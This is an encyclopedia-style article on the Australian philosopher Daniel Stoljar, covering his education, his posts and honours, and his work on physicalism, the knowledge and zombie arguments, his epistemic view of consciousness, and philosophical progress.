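# Daniel Stoljar: career, main books and work on large language models

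## Education, posts and honours

Daniel Stoljar (born 1967) is an Australian philosopher of mind and a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. He works mainly on physicalism, the thesis that everything is physical, and on whether conscious experience is a good reason to reject it. His books as sole author are *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), on why consciousness seems to resist explanation; *Physicalism* (2010), on what the thesis could mean and whether it is true; and *Philosophical Progress* (2017), in which he argues for optimism about philosophy. In 2024 he and Zhihe Vincent Zhang published an argument that ChatGPT does not think.

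"Everything is physical" is too vague to argue about as it stands. When Marshall, in *epistemic consciousness*, an interview for the magazine *3:AM*, asked Stoljar what it meant, he offered the outline of a definition. Physicalism is true just in case, for every property that anything has, some physical property necessitates it and is not metaphysically distinct from it. (Stoljar treats "materialism" and "physicalism" as two words for the same thesis.)

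One fact necessitates another if the first could not hold without the second. For example, the fact that a figure is square necessitates that it has four sides. Physicalists claim that the physical facts necessitate all the facts about what people feel and think. Dualists deny this. They hold that some mental properties are as fundamental as the most basic properties in physics, and that the physical facts do not determine them. If they are right, two people could be physically identical and still differ in what they feel.

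The definition needs the condition about distinctness. Suppose someone thinks that brain states give rise to pain by a law that could not have been otherwise, but that pain is something over and above the brain. On this view the physical facts necessitate the mental ones, but it would be odd to call the view physicalism. Much of the 2010 book is about the harder question of what makes a property physical.

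### Sydney and MIT

Stoljar went to the University of Sydney intending to become a historian, but he also studied philosophy. After he took a second-year course on the philosophy of mind, D. M. Armstrong, a leading physicalist and then professor of philosophy there, took him aside and told him "in no uncertain terms" that his future lay in philosophy. Stoljar told Marshall that he was also drawn to philosophy because he was desperate to see the world, which more or less meant the United States, and philosophy struck him as international in a way that history did not.

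Stoljar went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for his doctorate and published before he had finished it. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 109 works under his name, including "Emotivism and Truth Conditions" (1993), which is about moral language rather than consciousness. Emotivists hold that a person who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude to stealing rather than reporting a fact about it. An obvious objection is that moral sentences look just like sentences that do report facts, and people call them true and draw conclusions from them.

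Stoljar defended the emotivists by distinguishing what a moral sentence means from what a speaker does in uttering it, and a rich notion of truth conditions from a thin, "deflationary" one. On the deflationary notion, calling "stealing is wrong" true amounts to little more than calling stealing wrong. Simon Blackburn had argued that emotivists must explain why moral sentences appear to have truth conditions, and Paul Boghossian had argued that emotivism presupposes the rich notion for all non-moral sentences. Stoljar rejected both claims. He later wrote on deflationism about truth for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, most recently with Bradley Armour-Garb and James Woodbridge in 2021.

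In his doctoral thesis, *The content of physicalism*, Stoljar (1995) asked what the most plausible version of physicalism is and why it should matter whether the mind is physical. He complained that many philosophers were defending or attacking physicalism without an agreed idea of what it was. He wrote the thesis in MIT's Department of Linguistics and Philosophy, where his adviser was Ned Block, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness. Stoljar has continued to work on physicalism since.

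*The Content of Physicalism* consists of four essays. The first criticises non-reductive physicalism, whose defenders say that mental facts supervene on physical facts, meaning that there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. They add that this does not reduce mental properties to physical ones. Stoljar argues that these two claims, properly understood, are inconsistent. The second essay considers another way of developing the position, and Stoljar concludes that a physicalist has to be a reductive physicalist. The third essay therefore turns to reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties are physical properties.

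In the last essay, Stoljar asks why anyone should believe physicalism. He thought the most common reason was respect for science, and he quotes the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's remark that to renounce physicalism would be "to renounce the scruples of the natural scientist". Stoljar replies that the word "physical" is ambiguous. In a wide sense it covers any property that the empirical sciences are best placed to describe. In a stricter sense it covers only what a particular group of them, including contemporary physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, is best placed to describe. The dispute in philosophy of mind is about the strict sense, and a person could doubt that those particular sciences cover the mind while keeping the scruples of a scientist.

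This is a good argument against a poorly examined reason for accepting physicalism, but it doesn't settle whether physicalism is true. A physicalist who retreats to the wide sense gets the backing of science, but then almost anything that turned out to be open to empirical study would count as physical, including experience. Stoljar also concluded that if we have no special reason to accept physicalism in the strict sense, we have no strong reason to revise our idea of what a mental property is just to make the thesis true.

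Stoljar returned to non-reductive physicalism in a 2008 chapter, "Distinctions in Distinction". It addresses the worry that the position violates David Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, since non-reductive physicalists seem to say that mental properties are distinct from physical ones and necessitated by them. According to the summary on PhilPeople's *Daniel Stoljar*, he resolves the problem by asking which kind of distinctness is meant. Two things may be numerically distinct, have no parts in common, or be able to exist apart in a weaker or a stronger sense. For each kind, Stoljar argues, either the non-reductive physicalist's claim makes no sense or it is unclear that Hume's principle is true.

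He applied the same tools to the exclusion argument. When an arm goes up, something in the brain is enough to cause the movement. If the desire to raise the arm is distinct from that brain event, there seems to be nothing left for the desire to cause. In 2008 Stoljar thought that non-reductive physicalists could reject the principle behind this argument but dualists could not. By 2017, writing with Christian List, he thought that dualists could reject it too, on one understanding of "distinct".

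### Colorado and Canberra

After MIT, Stoljar worked at the University of Colorado Boulder and then at ANU in Canberra, where he grew up. His best-known paper from these early years is "A Neuron Doctrine in the Philosophy of Neuroscience" (1999), written with Ian Gold and published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. It argues against the view, which many people would accept, that a successful theory of the mind will be a neuroscientific theory.

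Gold and Stoljar distinguish two readings of the sentence. On the modest reading, the theory will come from the sciences of mind and brain working together, including psychology. Nearly everyone can accept this, and it rules out very little. On the ambitious reading, the biology of the brain will provide the theory by itself, without psychology. This is a substantive and highly controversial claim about the future of science, and they argue that neither the findings of neuroscience nor broader scientific and philosophical considerations support it. They worry that people accept the ambitious reading because the modest one is plausible.

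"Two Conceptions of the Physical" (2001) separates a conception of the physical tied to physical theory from one tied to physical objects. Stoljar made a similar move in the last essay of his thesis. PhilArchive counts 160 citations of the 2001 paper.

Stoljar was a Senior Fellow in the Philosophy Program of ANU's Research School of Social Sciences before he became Professor of Philosophy. The earlier title comes from an undated author's note in World of Books' *Books by Daniel Stoljar*. He was a professor by 2016–17, since an author's note on Google Play's *Daniel Stoljar* from his time as president of the Australasian Association of Philosophy gives him that title.

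ANU set up its Centre for Consciousness within the School of Philosophy in 2004, and David Chalmers, the best-known contemporary defender of dualism, directed it until 2014. Stoljar later became director. ANU School of Philosophy's *Centre for Consciousness* lists among the Centre's questions whether consciousness can fit into the natural world as science describes it, and what makes a mental state conscious. One proposed answer to the second question is that a state is conscious only if you are aware of being in it. Stoljar examined the main arguments for that view in a 2023 paper and found none of them persuasive.

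It is slightly unclear whether Stoljar still directs the Centre. In 2025 his ANU School of Philosophy profile, *Professor Daniel Stoljar*, listed him as Director of the Centre and Director of Undergraduate Teaching. In February 2026 the School's *Academics* page listed him only as Director of the Centre, with Bronwyn Finnigan in charge of undergraduate teaching. The School's *Centre for Consciousness Academics* page still named him as director in June 2026, but in July his profile listed only the teaching post. The School may have appointed a new director that month, but none of these pages names one, and they are inconsistent about the teaching post too. The July profile alone is weak evidence that he has stepped down.

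### Edited volumes

Stoljar has also co-edited three collections. *There's Something About Mary* (2004), edited with Peter Ludlow and Yujin Nagasawa, gathers essays on the knowledge argument, which Frank Jackson, now an emeritus professor at the Centre, made famous. The argument concerns Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about the world from black-and-white books and television lectures, including everything about how people see colour. According to the argument, if she learns something when she leaves the room and sees something red, then not all facts are physical, and physicalism is false.

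Stoljar co-edited *Introspection and Consciousness* (2012) with Declan Smithies. Introspection is the way a person knows their own present mental states, and the volume connects two debates about it, one over what makes self-knowledge special and the other over the nature of consciousness. In his own chapter, Stoljar responds to an argument by Fred Dretske that Dretske cannot know he is seeing his son. Dretske plainly can know this, so the argument must contain a mistake. Stoljar argues that its key phrases can be about either evidence or explanation, and that Dretske overlooks the difference.

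He adds that defending the diagnosis requires giving rationality a significant part in explaining how people know such things. In later work he has set out this "rationalist" theory of introspection more fully. On this theory, rational agents have a capacity to believe that they are in a conscious state when they are in it, much as they have a capacity to avoid obvious contradictions. To know your own mind by introspection is to use the first capacity. On the rival theory, you are already aware of any conscious state you are in. Stoljar's doubts about inner awareness give him a reason to look for an alternative.

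Stoljar edited the third collection, *Blockheads!* (2018), with Adam Pautz. It contains eighteen new essays on the work of Ned Block, Stoljar's former adviser. The title refers partly to a machine Block imagined, whose designers have stored a sensible reply for every point that a conversation of limited length could reach. The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Block argued that a machine that only looks up its replies has no intelligence, however good the conversation.

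Stoljar also debates Amy Kind in the book *What is Consciousness?* (2023). Both start by rejecting the "standard" physicalist view that today's physics, biology and neuroscience can explain consciousness, but only Kind concludes that we should be dualists.

### The Academy and the Association

The Australian Academy of the Humanities, one of the country's five Learned Academies, elected Stoljar a Fellow in 2010, according to its *Find Fellows* list. Campus Review's *Leading scholars elected to academy of the humanities* (2010) reports that he was one of twenty-four academics elected that year and ranks election among Australia's highest honours for the humanities.

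According to AustLit's *Fellow of the Australian Academy of the Humanities*, existing Fellows nominate candidates for election, the Academy's disciplinary sections vote by secret ballot, its Council settles a final list, and the Fellows vote on that list at their annual general meeting in November. The Academy now has more than 700 Fellows. It lists Stoljar under history as well as philosophy, as it does several other philosophers.

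The Australasian Association of Philosophy lists Stoljar as its president for 2016–17, after Jeanette Kennett of Macquarie University and before Frederick Kroon of the University of Auckland. The Association dates from 1923, and its presidents come from universities in Australia and New Zealand and usually serve for a year. In 2016 it began working with its American, British and Canadian counterparts to advocate for philosophy. Their concerns included the closure of philosophy departments.

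Stoljar gave his presidential address at the Association's conference in Adelaide in July 2017. In *Photos from a trip to Adelaide for the Australasian Association of Philosophy*, David Chalmers described its subject as "philosophy as synchronic history", that is, a history of how things stand at one time. The subject suited Stoljar, who had gone to university to study history. He had made a similar point to Marshall, saying that there is no science of the Spanish Civil War, if science means what physicists do, but that people have still found out a great deal about it and written fantastic books. He expected much research in the philosophy of mind to become more like history than physics, producing detailed descriptions of consciousness that can be true or false.

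## Ignorance and Imagination (2006): why consciousness seems to resist explanation

Stoljar's first book, *Ignorance and Imagination*, starts from a contradiction, as David Papineau (2007) explains in his review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. We have good reason to think that facts about experience depend entirely on facts that do not themselves involve experience, such as facts about neurons, but there are also well-known arguments that they don't. Like an ordinary physicalist, Stoljar thinks science gives us overwhelming reason to accept the dependence, so the arguments against it must go wrong somewhere. He explains their failure in a more unusual way, by saying that we don't know enough about the physical world to rely on them.

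### The two arguments

The knowledge argument is the one about Mary and her black-and-white room. Let P be the complete physical description of the world, and let Q be a truth about experience, such as what it is like to see red. Telles de Menezes (2017), in *A posteriori physicalism and phenomenal concepts*, lays the argument out like this:

1. Nobody can deduce Q from P by reasoning alone. (Mary knows P, and she still learns something when she sees red.)
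2. If nobody can deduce Q from P by reasoning alone, P does not necessitate Q.
3. If P does not necessitate Q, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

The conceivability argument uses the idea of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. A zombie would wince and complain of a toothache but feel no pain.

1. We can conceive of a world in which P is true and Q is false.
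2. If we can conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Both arguments move from what we can work out or imagine to what the world is like. Many physicalists object to that move, the second step in each argument, but Stoljar does not. Brie Gertler notes in *The role of ignorance in the problem of consciousness*, a critical review of the book, that he rejects dualism but defends the use of conceivability arguments.

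### The epistemic view

Stoljar's position, which he calls the epistemic view, has two parts. The first is the ignorance hypothesis, that there is a type of non-experiential fact that is relevant to the nature of consciousness and that we do not know. He means a whole type of fact, not a detail such as the number of neurons in your head. The second is that if this hypothesis is true, neither argument should persuade us.

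The conceivability argument appeals to a zombie that shares all physical facts with you. In *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness* (2020), Stoljar argues that it fails on either reading of "all physical facts".

If the phrase covers the facts we don't know, then we cannot conceive of the zombie, at least in the sense that matters. As Stoljar explained to Marshall, you can conceive of something in this sense only if you know what it would take for it to be true. We don't know what it would take for a creature to match us in physical respects that nobody has thought of. We can still say the words, just as we can say "a proof that this conjecture is false" without knowing whether there could be one.

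Now suppose the phrase leaves out the physical facts we don't know about. Then perhaps we can conceive of the zombie, and perhaps it is possible. But this zombie matches us only in the physical facts we know about, so its possibility would show only that those facts alone don't determine experience, which a physicalist can accept.

The same reply works for Mary. If her books contain only the kinds of physical fact that we know, she may be surprised when she sees red because the books are incomplete. If they also contain the kinds we don't know, we can't tell whether she would be surprised.

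Stoljar illustrates this with an example about slugs, borrowed from "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), the article in which Jackson introduced Mary. The slugs are intelligent and live on a mosaic of triangular and pie-shaped tiles. Some of the pie-shaped tiles form circles. Because the slugs can detect triangles and circles but not the pie-shaped tiles, they are puzzled about circles, which no arrangement of triangles can form.

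A slug dualist might argue that a mosaic with exactly the same triangles but no circles is conceivable, and therefore possible, so circles are a fundamental feature of the slugs' world. Such a mosaic is possible, since the triangles don't necessitate the circles, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the pie-shaped tiles do necessitate them. Another slug might deny that there are any circles, and another might insist that triangles must somehow be enough. All three would be mistaken because they don't know about the pie-shaped tiles.

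An obvious complaint is that "we don't know" is not a theory. Stoljar imagines a man called Bill who gathers an audience to hear his theory of some phenomenon and then announces that he has no idea. Stoljar thinks he is better off than Bill because the question of what explains consciousness is separate from the question of whether any physical facts necessitate it. The epistemic view is about the second question. The arguments about Mary and zombies are supposed to prove that no physical facts necessitate consciousness, and Stoljar gives the definite answer that these arguments are not persuasive.

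Stoljar's view also differs from that of the philosopher Colin McGinn, who holds that human biology prevents us from solving the problem of consciousness. Stoljar agrees that we are missing something but sees no reason to think we always will be. To know that the answer is out of reach, we would need to know the limits of human knowledge and that the answer lies outside them, and we know neither. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether our ignorance is permanent. If the slugs don't know about the pie-shaped tiles, their argument about circles is bad even if they discover the tiles next year.

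### Why think we are ignorant?

The slug example shows only how the epistemic view could be true. Stoljar gave Marshall three reasons to think it is true. The general reason is that we should never assume we know everything. This is right but gives the view little support, since what we don't know may have nothing to do with consciousness. The explanatory reason is that the hypothesis would explain our situation, in which we have strong reason to think that experience depends on the physical world but can't see how it could. How much this supports the hypothesis depends on whether other explanations fail.

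Stoljar also argues from historical cases. Descartes argued that no purely physical thing could use language intelligently, and the twentieth-century philosopher C. D. Broad argued that chemical facts must be something over and above physical ones. According to Papineau, Stoljar thinks each lacked relevant knowledge. Descartes did not have the modern idea of computation, and Broad did not know the quantum theory of chemical bonding. Once people had these ideas, they could see how the physical facts might be enough.

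These cases are good evidence that clever people can mistake their own ignorance for a gap in nature. They also count against McGinn's pessimism, since in both the ignorance was temporary. But Papineau observes that computation and bonding are most naturally understood in terms of what things cause and do. Dualists dispute that experience can be understood this way, so the cases may not apply to it.

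### The rival replies

Stoljar's case for the epistemic view depends partly on the other options being worse. He rejects eliminativism, the view that there is no such thing as experience, because it denies obvious facts. He objects to dualism because, if experience is fundamental, it is hard to see how it fits into the rest of nature as well as it evidently does. He also thinks dualists infer too much, since even if consciousness doesn't derive from the features of matter that we know about, it may still derive from something we don't know about.

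Physicalists whom Stoljar calls "standard" try to answer the arguments without assuming that we are ignorant of anything relevant. Some say that when Mary leaves the room, she learns no new fact and gains only abilities, such as being able to imagine red. Others accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible.

Papineau thinks the book treats this last group unfairly. Stoljar defends the step from conceivable to possible on the grounds that philosophers use it all the time. Hilary Putnam, for example, argued against behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of how you behave, by describing a perfect actor who behaves just like someone else but differs from them mentally. Papineau replies that behaviourists were usually making a claim about what mental words mean, which a conceivable counterexample can refute. Physicalists are making an empirical claim,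 so it is less clear that a conceivable counterexample counts against it.

Late in the book, Stoljar suggests that "conceivable" should just mean "appears possible". Papineau replies that physicalists could then agree that zombies appear possible and explain why the appearance is misleading. This is a fair point, but physicalists would still need an explanation, and Stoljar had already attacked the most popular one.

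That explanation is called the phenomenal concept strategy. Stoljar coined the name in *Physicalism and phenomenal concepts* (2005), where he argues that no version of the strategy works. David Chalmers takes the name from him in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*. Short biographies sometimes misleadingly list the strategy among Stoljar's ideas.

A phenomenal concept is a concept of a type of experience, such as the one you use to think about what seeing red is like. On a common version of the strategy, you can have such a concept only if you have had the experience. Mary can't deduce Q from P because she lacks a concept, and when she leaves the room she learns an old fact in a new way. Physical truths can then necessitate truths about experience even though nobody could work this out a priori (by reasoning alone), so zombies would be conceivable but impossible.

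Stoljar replies by distinguishing two things that "a priori" might mean here. An "if-then" statement is a priori if a sufficiently logical person who has all the concepts in it can know that it is true. It is *a priori synthesizable* if such a person could know this with only the concepts in the "if" part. Take his example:

*If x is a number, then x is not a red sensation.*

This is a priori, but a person who had only the concept of a number couldn't work it out, because they would not understand the second half. Similarly, if Mary lacks the concepts in Q, it follows that "if P, then Q" isn't a priori synthesizable. It doesn't follow that the statement isn't a priori at all, which is what the strategy needs.

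Stoljar separately argues that a missing concept isn't what stops Mary from deducing the truths about experience from the physical truths. Suppose she leaves the room, sees colours, and is then recaptured. Selective amnesia leaves her remembering what the sensation of green is like, but not that Granny Smith apples cause it. This "experienced Mary" has the phenomenal concepts and still can't make the deduction.

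Telles de Menezes disputes both arguments. Mary could know that a number is not a red sensation without ever having seen red, since she knows that numbers aren't sensations. So the example is a poor model for "if P, then Q". And when experienced Mary forgets what apples do to people, she loses some of her physical knowledge, so it's no surprise that she can't make the deduction.

The first reply does not seem to succeed, because Stoljar can grant that his example is unlike "if P, then Q" and still ask why needing an experience to acquire a concept should make the statement a posteriori, meaning that reasoning alone could never establish it. The second reply depends on what Mary forgets. If she remembers the textbook fact that apples cause what people call green sensations, and forgets only that this is the sensation she remembers, she has lost nothing that was in her textbooks and Stoljar's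 point still holds.

Stoljar ends the 2005 paper by recommending a "missing concept strategy" instead. This fits well with the epistemic view, on which the concepts we lack concern the physical.

### Do we already know what kind of fact matters?

Stoljar thinks the most interesting objection to the epistemic view is that the ignorance hypothesis is false. Critics can accept that there is a lot we don't know and still argue that we know what kind of fact any physical fact must be, for example objective or structural, and can see that no fact of that kind could necessitate experience. Stoljar joked to Marshall that he keeps giving "completely clear and devastating reasons" why the objection fails, but his opponents don't change their minds.

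Stoljar roughly follows Thomas Nagel on objectivity. On this view, you can understand an objective truth in many ways but a subjective truth in only one, so a person could understand an objective truth without understanding a subjective one. But this doesn't show that objective truths can't necessitate subjective ones, and the conceivability argument is about necessitation.

Papineau accepts the general point but isn't satisfied. In the book's example, if John is a number, John is not in pain. This is another case of a fact ruling out an experience, and it gives us no idea how a physical fact could guarantee that an experience is present. Papineau also thinks Stoljar's moderation makes his position harder to defend. McGinn and Bertrand Russell held that the missing facts are quite unlike any we know, which makes it a little easier to believe that they would clear up the problem. If they are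 ordinary scientific facts of the sort Descartes and Broad lacked, it is hard to see how learning them could make zombies inconceivable.

A slug who found out about the pie-shaped tiles would see at once how they make a circle, but nobody can describe a physical fact that would explain pain in the same way. This is the most serious problem for the view. Stoljar can reply that the slugs couldn't have described the tiles beforehand either. That is a good reply, but he could give it however long we went without finding such a fact, so it is hard to say what would count against the ignorance hypothesis.

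Stoljar replies that the word "structure" has "umpteen meanings" and that none of them gives a workable objection. He goes through three of them in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?* (2015). An example he gives elsewhere suggests the difficulty. Fish are pleasingly symmetrical, which seems to be neither a logical fact nor a causal one. If "structural" covers only logical and causal facts, then not every fact about the physical world is structural. If we broaden the word to include the symmetry of fish, it becomes much less obvious that structural facts can't necessitate experience.

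Other philosophers have claimed that we already know the relevant facts. In the 2020 paper, Stoljar discusses Jerry Fodor's remark that consciousness seems to depend on the large-scale organisation of matter rather than its ultimate nature. Stoljar agrees but thinks there may be facts about this organisation that we don't know. David Lewis wrote that we understand ordinary matter under mild conditions very well, and the brain is made of ordinary matter. Stoljar replies that we understand some features of the brain, such as how its mass depends on the mass of its parts, but not how consciousness depends on the brain.

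A functionalist might say instead that only functional facts matter, roughly facts about what a state does rather than what it is made of. Stoljar answers that if "functional" has no limits, unknown facts can be functional too. If the term covers only causal roles, he thinks the conceivability argument refutes the claim that nothing else matters. He can consistently use that argument here because he thinks it works against anyone who says that the facts we already know about are enough.

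### Russellian monism

Russell thought that physics describes only the causal structure of the world. Russellian monists add that certain properties must underlie that structure, and that the same properties help to make up consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* presents the view as an account of what those properties are, which physics does not provide.

Stoljar treats Russellian monism as one form of the epistemic view, though not the most plausible. In *Four Kinds of Russellian Monism* (2013) he distinguishes four versions and finds only the fourth viable. You can accept the ignorance hypothesis without accepting Russell's theory of knowledge or agreeing that the missing facts are non-structural. In *Panpsychism and Non-standard Materialism* (2019) he describes an alternative he names after Nagel, on which the missing properties are those that a true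 and complete physics would include but ours does not.

In the same paper, Stoljar argues against panpsychism, here the view that even the basic constituents of matter have mental properties. Besides being hard to believe, the view seems to raise the original problems again. We can apparently conceive of a world with the same electrons, having the same mental properties, in which people feel nothing. Panpsychists could borrow Stoljar's own reply, that we can't properly conceive of such a world because we can't imagine an electron's mental properties. He answers that any experience, imaginable or not, involves being aware of something, and that this is enough to raise the original problems.

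### The debate with Amy Kind

In *What Is Consciousness?* (2023), which has a foreword by Jackson, Kind and Stoljar each make an opening statement and then reply to each other twice. Stoljar defends what he now calls non-standard physicalism, which combines physicalism with the ignorance hypothesis. He asks whether physicalism and the existence of consciousness can both be true, and his answer is "that we are missing something" (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Stoljar's Epistemic View and Non-Standard Physicalism*). He regards physicalism as an empirical matter and doesn't claim to prove it, but he claims that there is no persuasive "here and now" argument that it conflicts with consciousness.

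Kind defends "dualism 2.0". According to Closer To Truth's *Kind’s Dualism 2.0*, she holds that experiences are an irreducible part of the world, just as physical events are, but she does not believe in souls or mental substances. She thinks two kinds of activity need not involve two kinds of thing. She denies that this is spooky, and gives mathematics as an example of something that is neither reducible to the physical nor magical. Unlike panpsychism, her view does not require experience to be present at the fundamental level of matter.

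She first replied to Stoljar in *Ignorance is no defense* (2023), which argues that the epistemic view is unsatisfactory, and then in "The Consciousness Slugathon". She also wrote a chapter on the slugs with Torin Alter and Robert Howell.

Kind can't yet state the laws that connect experiences to physical events, but she points out that physicalists haven't given precise physical descriptions of conscious states either. She hopes that a better understanding of causation will show how experiences can cause anything. So Kind and Stoljar both rely on something nobody has found. Stoljar has the easier task, because his main claim is only that certain arguments against physicalism fail, which could be true even if dualism were true. If he is right about those arguments, Kind needs a reason to be a dualist that would still hold if much about the physical world were unknown.

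## Physicalism (2010) and Philosophical Progress (2017)

In his 2010 book *Physicalism*, Stoljar concludes that no version of physicalism is both true and deserving of the name. He had worked since his 1995 thesis on two questions raised by the claim that everything is physical. One is what it means to be physical, and the other is what it takes for everything to be physical when so many things seem not to be. In his 2001 entry *Physicalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that the same questions arise for the view, traditionally attributed to Thales, that everything is water.

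### What it takes for everything to be physical

Stoljar borrows an example from David Lewis. A picture made of dots can be symmetrical or cluttered, but these features are only patterns in the dots, and you can't change them without changing a dot. Physicalists think that minds, living things and societies are patterns in the physical world in much the same way. So we might say that physicalism is true if any exact physical copy of our world would be a copy in every respect.

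This is nearly right, but it would make physicalism false in our world merely because there could be another world just like ours with an added experience that has no effect on anything. That other world would be a physical copy of ours but not a copy in every respect. Frank Jackson's solution is to consider only *minimal* copies, which contain what is physical in our world and nothing extra.

The outline definition Stoljar gave Marshall, on which physical properties necessitate all the others, is about properties rather than things. A definition about things would be too weak, because a dualist could agree that every particular thing is physical and add that some things also have fundamental mental properties. It might also be too strong in another respect. It is hard to say which physical object the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit is, but this doesn't threaten physicalism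 if the physical facts guarantee that the court exists.

Most physicalists think physicalism is true but could have been false, so it makes sense to describe a merely possible world and ask whether physicalism would be true there. Stoljar's 2010 argument depends on doing this.

### Two conceptions of a physical property

In 2001 Stoljar distinguished two conceptions of a physical property. On the *theory-based* conception, a property is physical if physical theory describes it, as it does mass. On the *object-based* conception, a property is physical if a complete account of the nature of ordinary physical objects, such as rocks, trees and planets, would have to include it. Each conception also counts as physical any property that depends entirely on properties that meet its condition.

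The answers differ if physics leaves something out. For example, if Russell was right that physics describes only the causal structure of the world, whatever else there is to a rock would be physical on the object-based conception but not on the theory-based one.

In "Two Conceptions of the Physical", Stoljar uses this difference to resolve a conflict between four claims. The abstract on PhilArchive lists them in technical terms, but they amount to this:

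1. If physicalism is true, someone who knew all the physical truths could work out all the others by reasoning alone.
2. Nobody could do that.
3. If physicalism is false, experiences have no effects.
4. Experiences have effects.

Each claim is tempting, but they can't all be true. On the theory-based conception, Stoljar finds it plausible that nobody could deduce the truths about experience from the physical truths. But experiences could still have effects, since they might depend on features of ordinary objects that physical theory omits. On the object-based conception, he doubts that the deduction is impossible, because nobody has a complete account of physical objects and so nobody can say what would follow from one. This is an early form of the epistemic view.

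Stoljar later told Marshall that a physical property is either a distinctive property of physical objects or one that explains those distinctive properties. He doesn't think this is viciously circular, because "physical" means different things when applied to objects and to properties, and we can pick out physical objects by example.

### The 2010 argument

Stoljar tests definitions of physicalism by what he calls the method of cases. He describes a possible world and asks whether physicalism is true there, first according to the definition and then as philosophers normally understand it. If the answers differ, the definition fails to capture physicalism.

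Stoljar begins with a narrow definition, the Starting Point View. On this view, a physical property must be distinctive of ordinary physical objects such as rocks and washing machines. It must also appear in a physical theory, be objective, be open to scientific discovery, and not be distinctive of souls, ectoplasm and the like. Stoljar thinks this version of physicalism deserves the name but is false, because fields and quantum wave-function states have properties quite unlike those of a washing machine, and nothing distinctive of washing machines necessitates those properties.

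Physicalists therefore need the other part of the account. A property of a field can count as physical because it explains why washing machines are solid. But does "explains" mean "actually explains" or "possibly explains"? (In the book Stoljar asks whether the relevant physical theory has to be true in the actual world or only in some possible world, but the problem is the same.)

If it means "actually explains", then a property is physical only if it helps to explain ordinary objects in our world. In what Stoljar calls the twin-physics world, rocks and washing machines seem just like ours, but in place of mass, charge and spin they have three quite different fundamental properties, twin-mass, twin-charge and twin-spin. These properties aren't ghostly, and physicalism seems to be true there. But twin-mass doesn't explain anything in our world, so on this definition it isn't physical and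 physicalism is false in the twin-physics world.

If "explains" instead means "possibly explains", a property is physical if it explains ordinary objects in some possible world. Twin-mass then counts as physical. But so do the distinctive properties of souls, because in a classical dualist world we can't fully explain how human bodies move without mentioning souls. On this definition physicalism is true in a world of immaterial souls, which is absurd.

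The argument resembles a dilemma posed by the philosopher Carl Hempel. If we define the physical by present-day physics, physicalism is false, because present-day physics is surely incomplete. If we define it by a future, ideal physics, we don't know what physicalism claims, because we don't know what that physics will contain, and it might even include mental items.

In 2001 Stoljar thought that Hempel's dilemma was not a serious problem for physicalists. He argued that we understand many concepts we can't define, and that we have good examples of physical theories, from medieval impetus physics to quantum mechanics. He also pointed out that impetus would be a physical property even though nothing has it, and that physicalism would be true in a world that impetus physics completely described. The twin-physics world illustrates a similar point with properties that no actual theory mentions.

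Stoljar told Marshall that debates about Hempel's dilemma get stuck on how optimistic to be about present science. He was following Lewis's advice to restate philosophical problems about time as problems about possibility. The restatement is an improvement, because what physicalism *means* shouldn't depend on how close physicists are to completing physics.

### Is the twin-physics world physical?

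Stoljar needs physicalism to be clearly true in the twin-physics world. Baltimore (2013), in *Stoljar's Twin-Physics World*, argues that Stoljar hasn't said enough about that world. Twin-charge could be a conscious property of the sort panpsychists believe in, and then physicalism would be false there. Stoljar says he isn't imagining properties that are mental, spiritual or like any standard example of the nonphysical, but Baltimore answers that they could still be nonphysical in some non-standard way.

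Stoljar could add that the twin properties aren't even similar to nonphysical ones. But then physicalists could say that twin-mass is physical because it is similar to mass. Stoljar had already rejected that suggestion, partly because anything is similar to anything else in some respect. Baltimore argues that Stoljar can't reject physicalists' appeals to similarity and then rely on one himself.

Baltimore finds the same problem in Stoljar's treatment of the *via negativa*, the proposal to define the physical by what it is not. Stoljar objects that you can't explain what a dog is by saying that it is not a cat, a hamster, a donkey and so on, but he describes twin-mass in the same way.

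Stoljar has a partial answer to this. Describing one imaginary world is easier than defining a word. Being told that the animal in a story is not a cat can be useful, even if we can't define "dog" by listing what dogs are not. But this doesn't explain why we are so ready to call twin-mass physical once we hear that it isn't mental or spiritual.

Barbara Montero (2012), who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks that Stoljar's own judgements about possible worlds fit the via negativa better than any other definition. She thinks "physical" is less like "dog" than like "organic food", which we can define by a short list of pesticides and chemicals that it must not contain. The list for "physical" would forbid the fundamentally mental, the fundamentally normative and the spiritual. This definition gives the right answer about both the twin-physics world and the dualist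 world, so it seriously challenges Stoljar's conclusion. Its weakness is that we need some principle for deciding what goes on the list. Montero suggests that the forbidden items smell of theology, but she admits that this is loose.

She also asks why the Starting Point View deserves the name "physicalism" when it is false in worlds that seem entirely physical, including one with just our fundamental physics and whatever follows from it. This is a fair question, but Stoljar could give up that claim and keep his conclusion, because if the Starting Point View is false, it can't be a version of physicalism that is true and deserves the name.

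Stoljar argued that "physicalism" has no good definition, but he didn't think this should end the debate about consciousness. We can still ask whether nonmental properties necessitate experience, which doesn't require the word "physical". His argument also doesn't undermine the epistemic view, because he states that view in terms of non-experiential facts. It is harder to explain why he called his own position "non-standard physicalism" in 2023, unless he was using the word loosely.

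### The case for optimism

In *Philosophical Progress*, Stoljar turns from physicalism to philosophy as a whole. He calls himself a "reasonable optimist", meaning that he thinks philosophers have solved reasonably many of their problems and that we should expect them to solve reasonably many more. He disagrees with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, who said that as far as anyone can tell no philosopher has ever solved a problem.

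He thinks many pessimists reason as follows. A big question that philosophers are debating now must be unsolved, or they wouldn't be debating it. If philosophers were debating the same question centuries ago, it has remained unsolved despite centuries of work. If this case is typical, the history of philosophy is a history of people failing to answer their questions.

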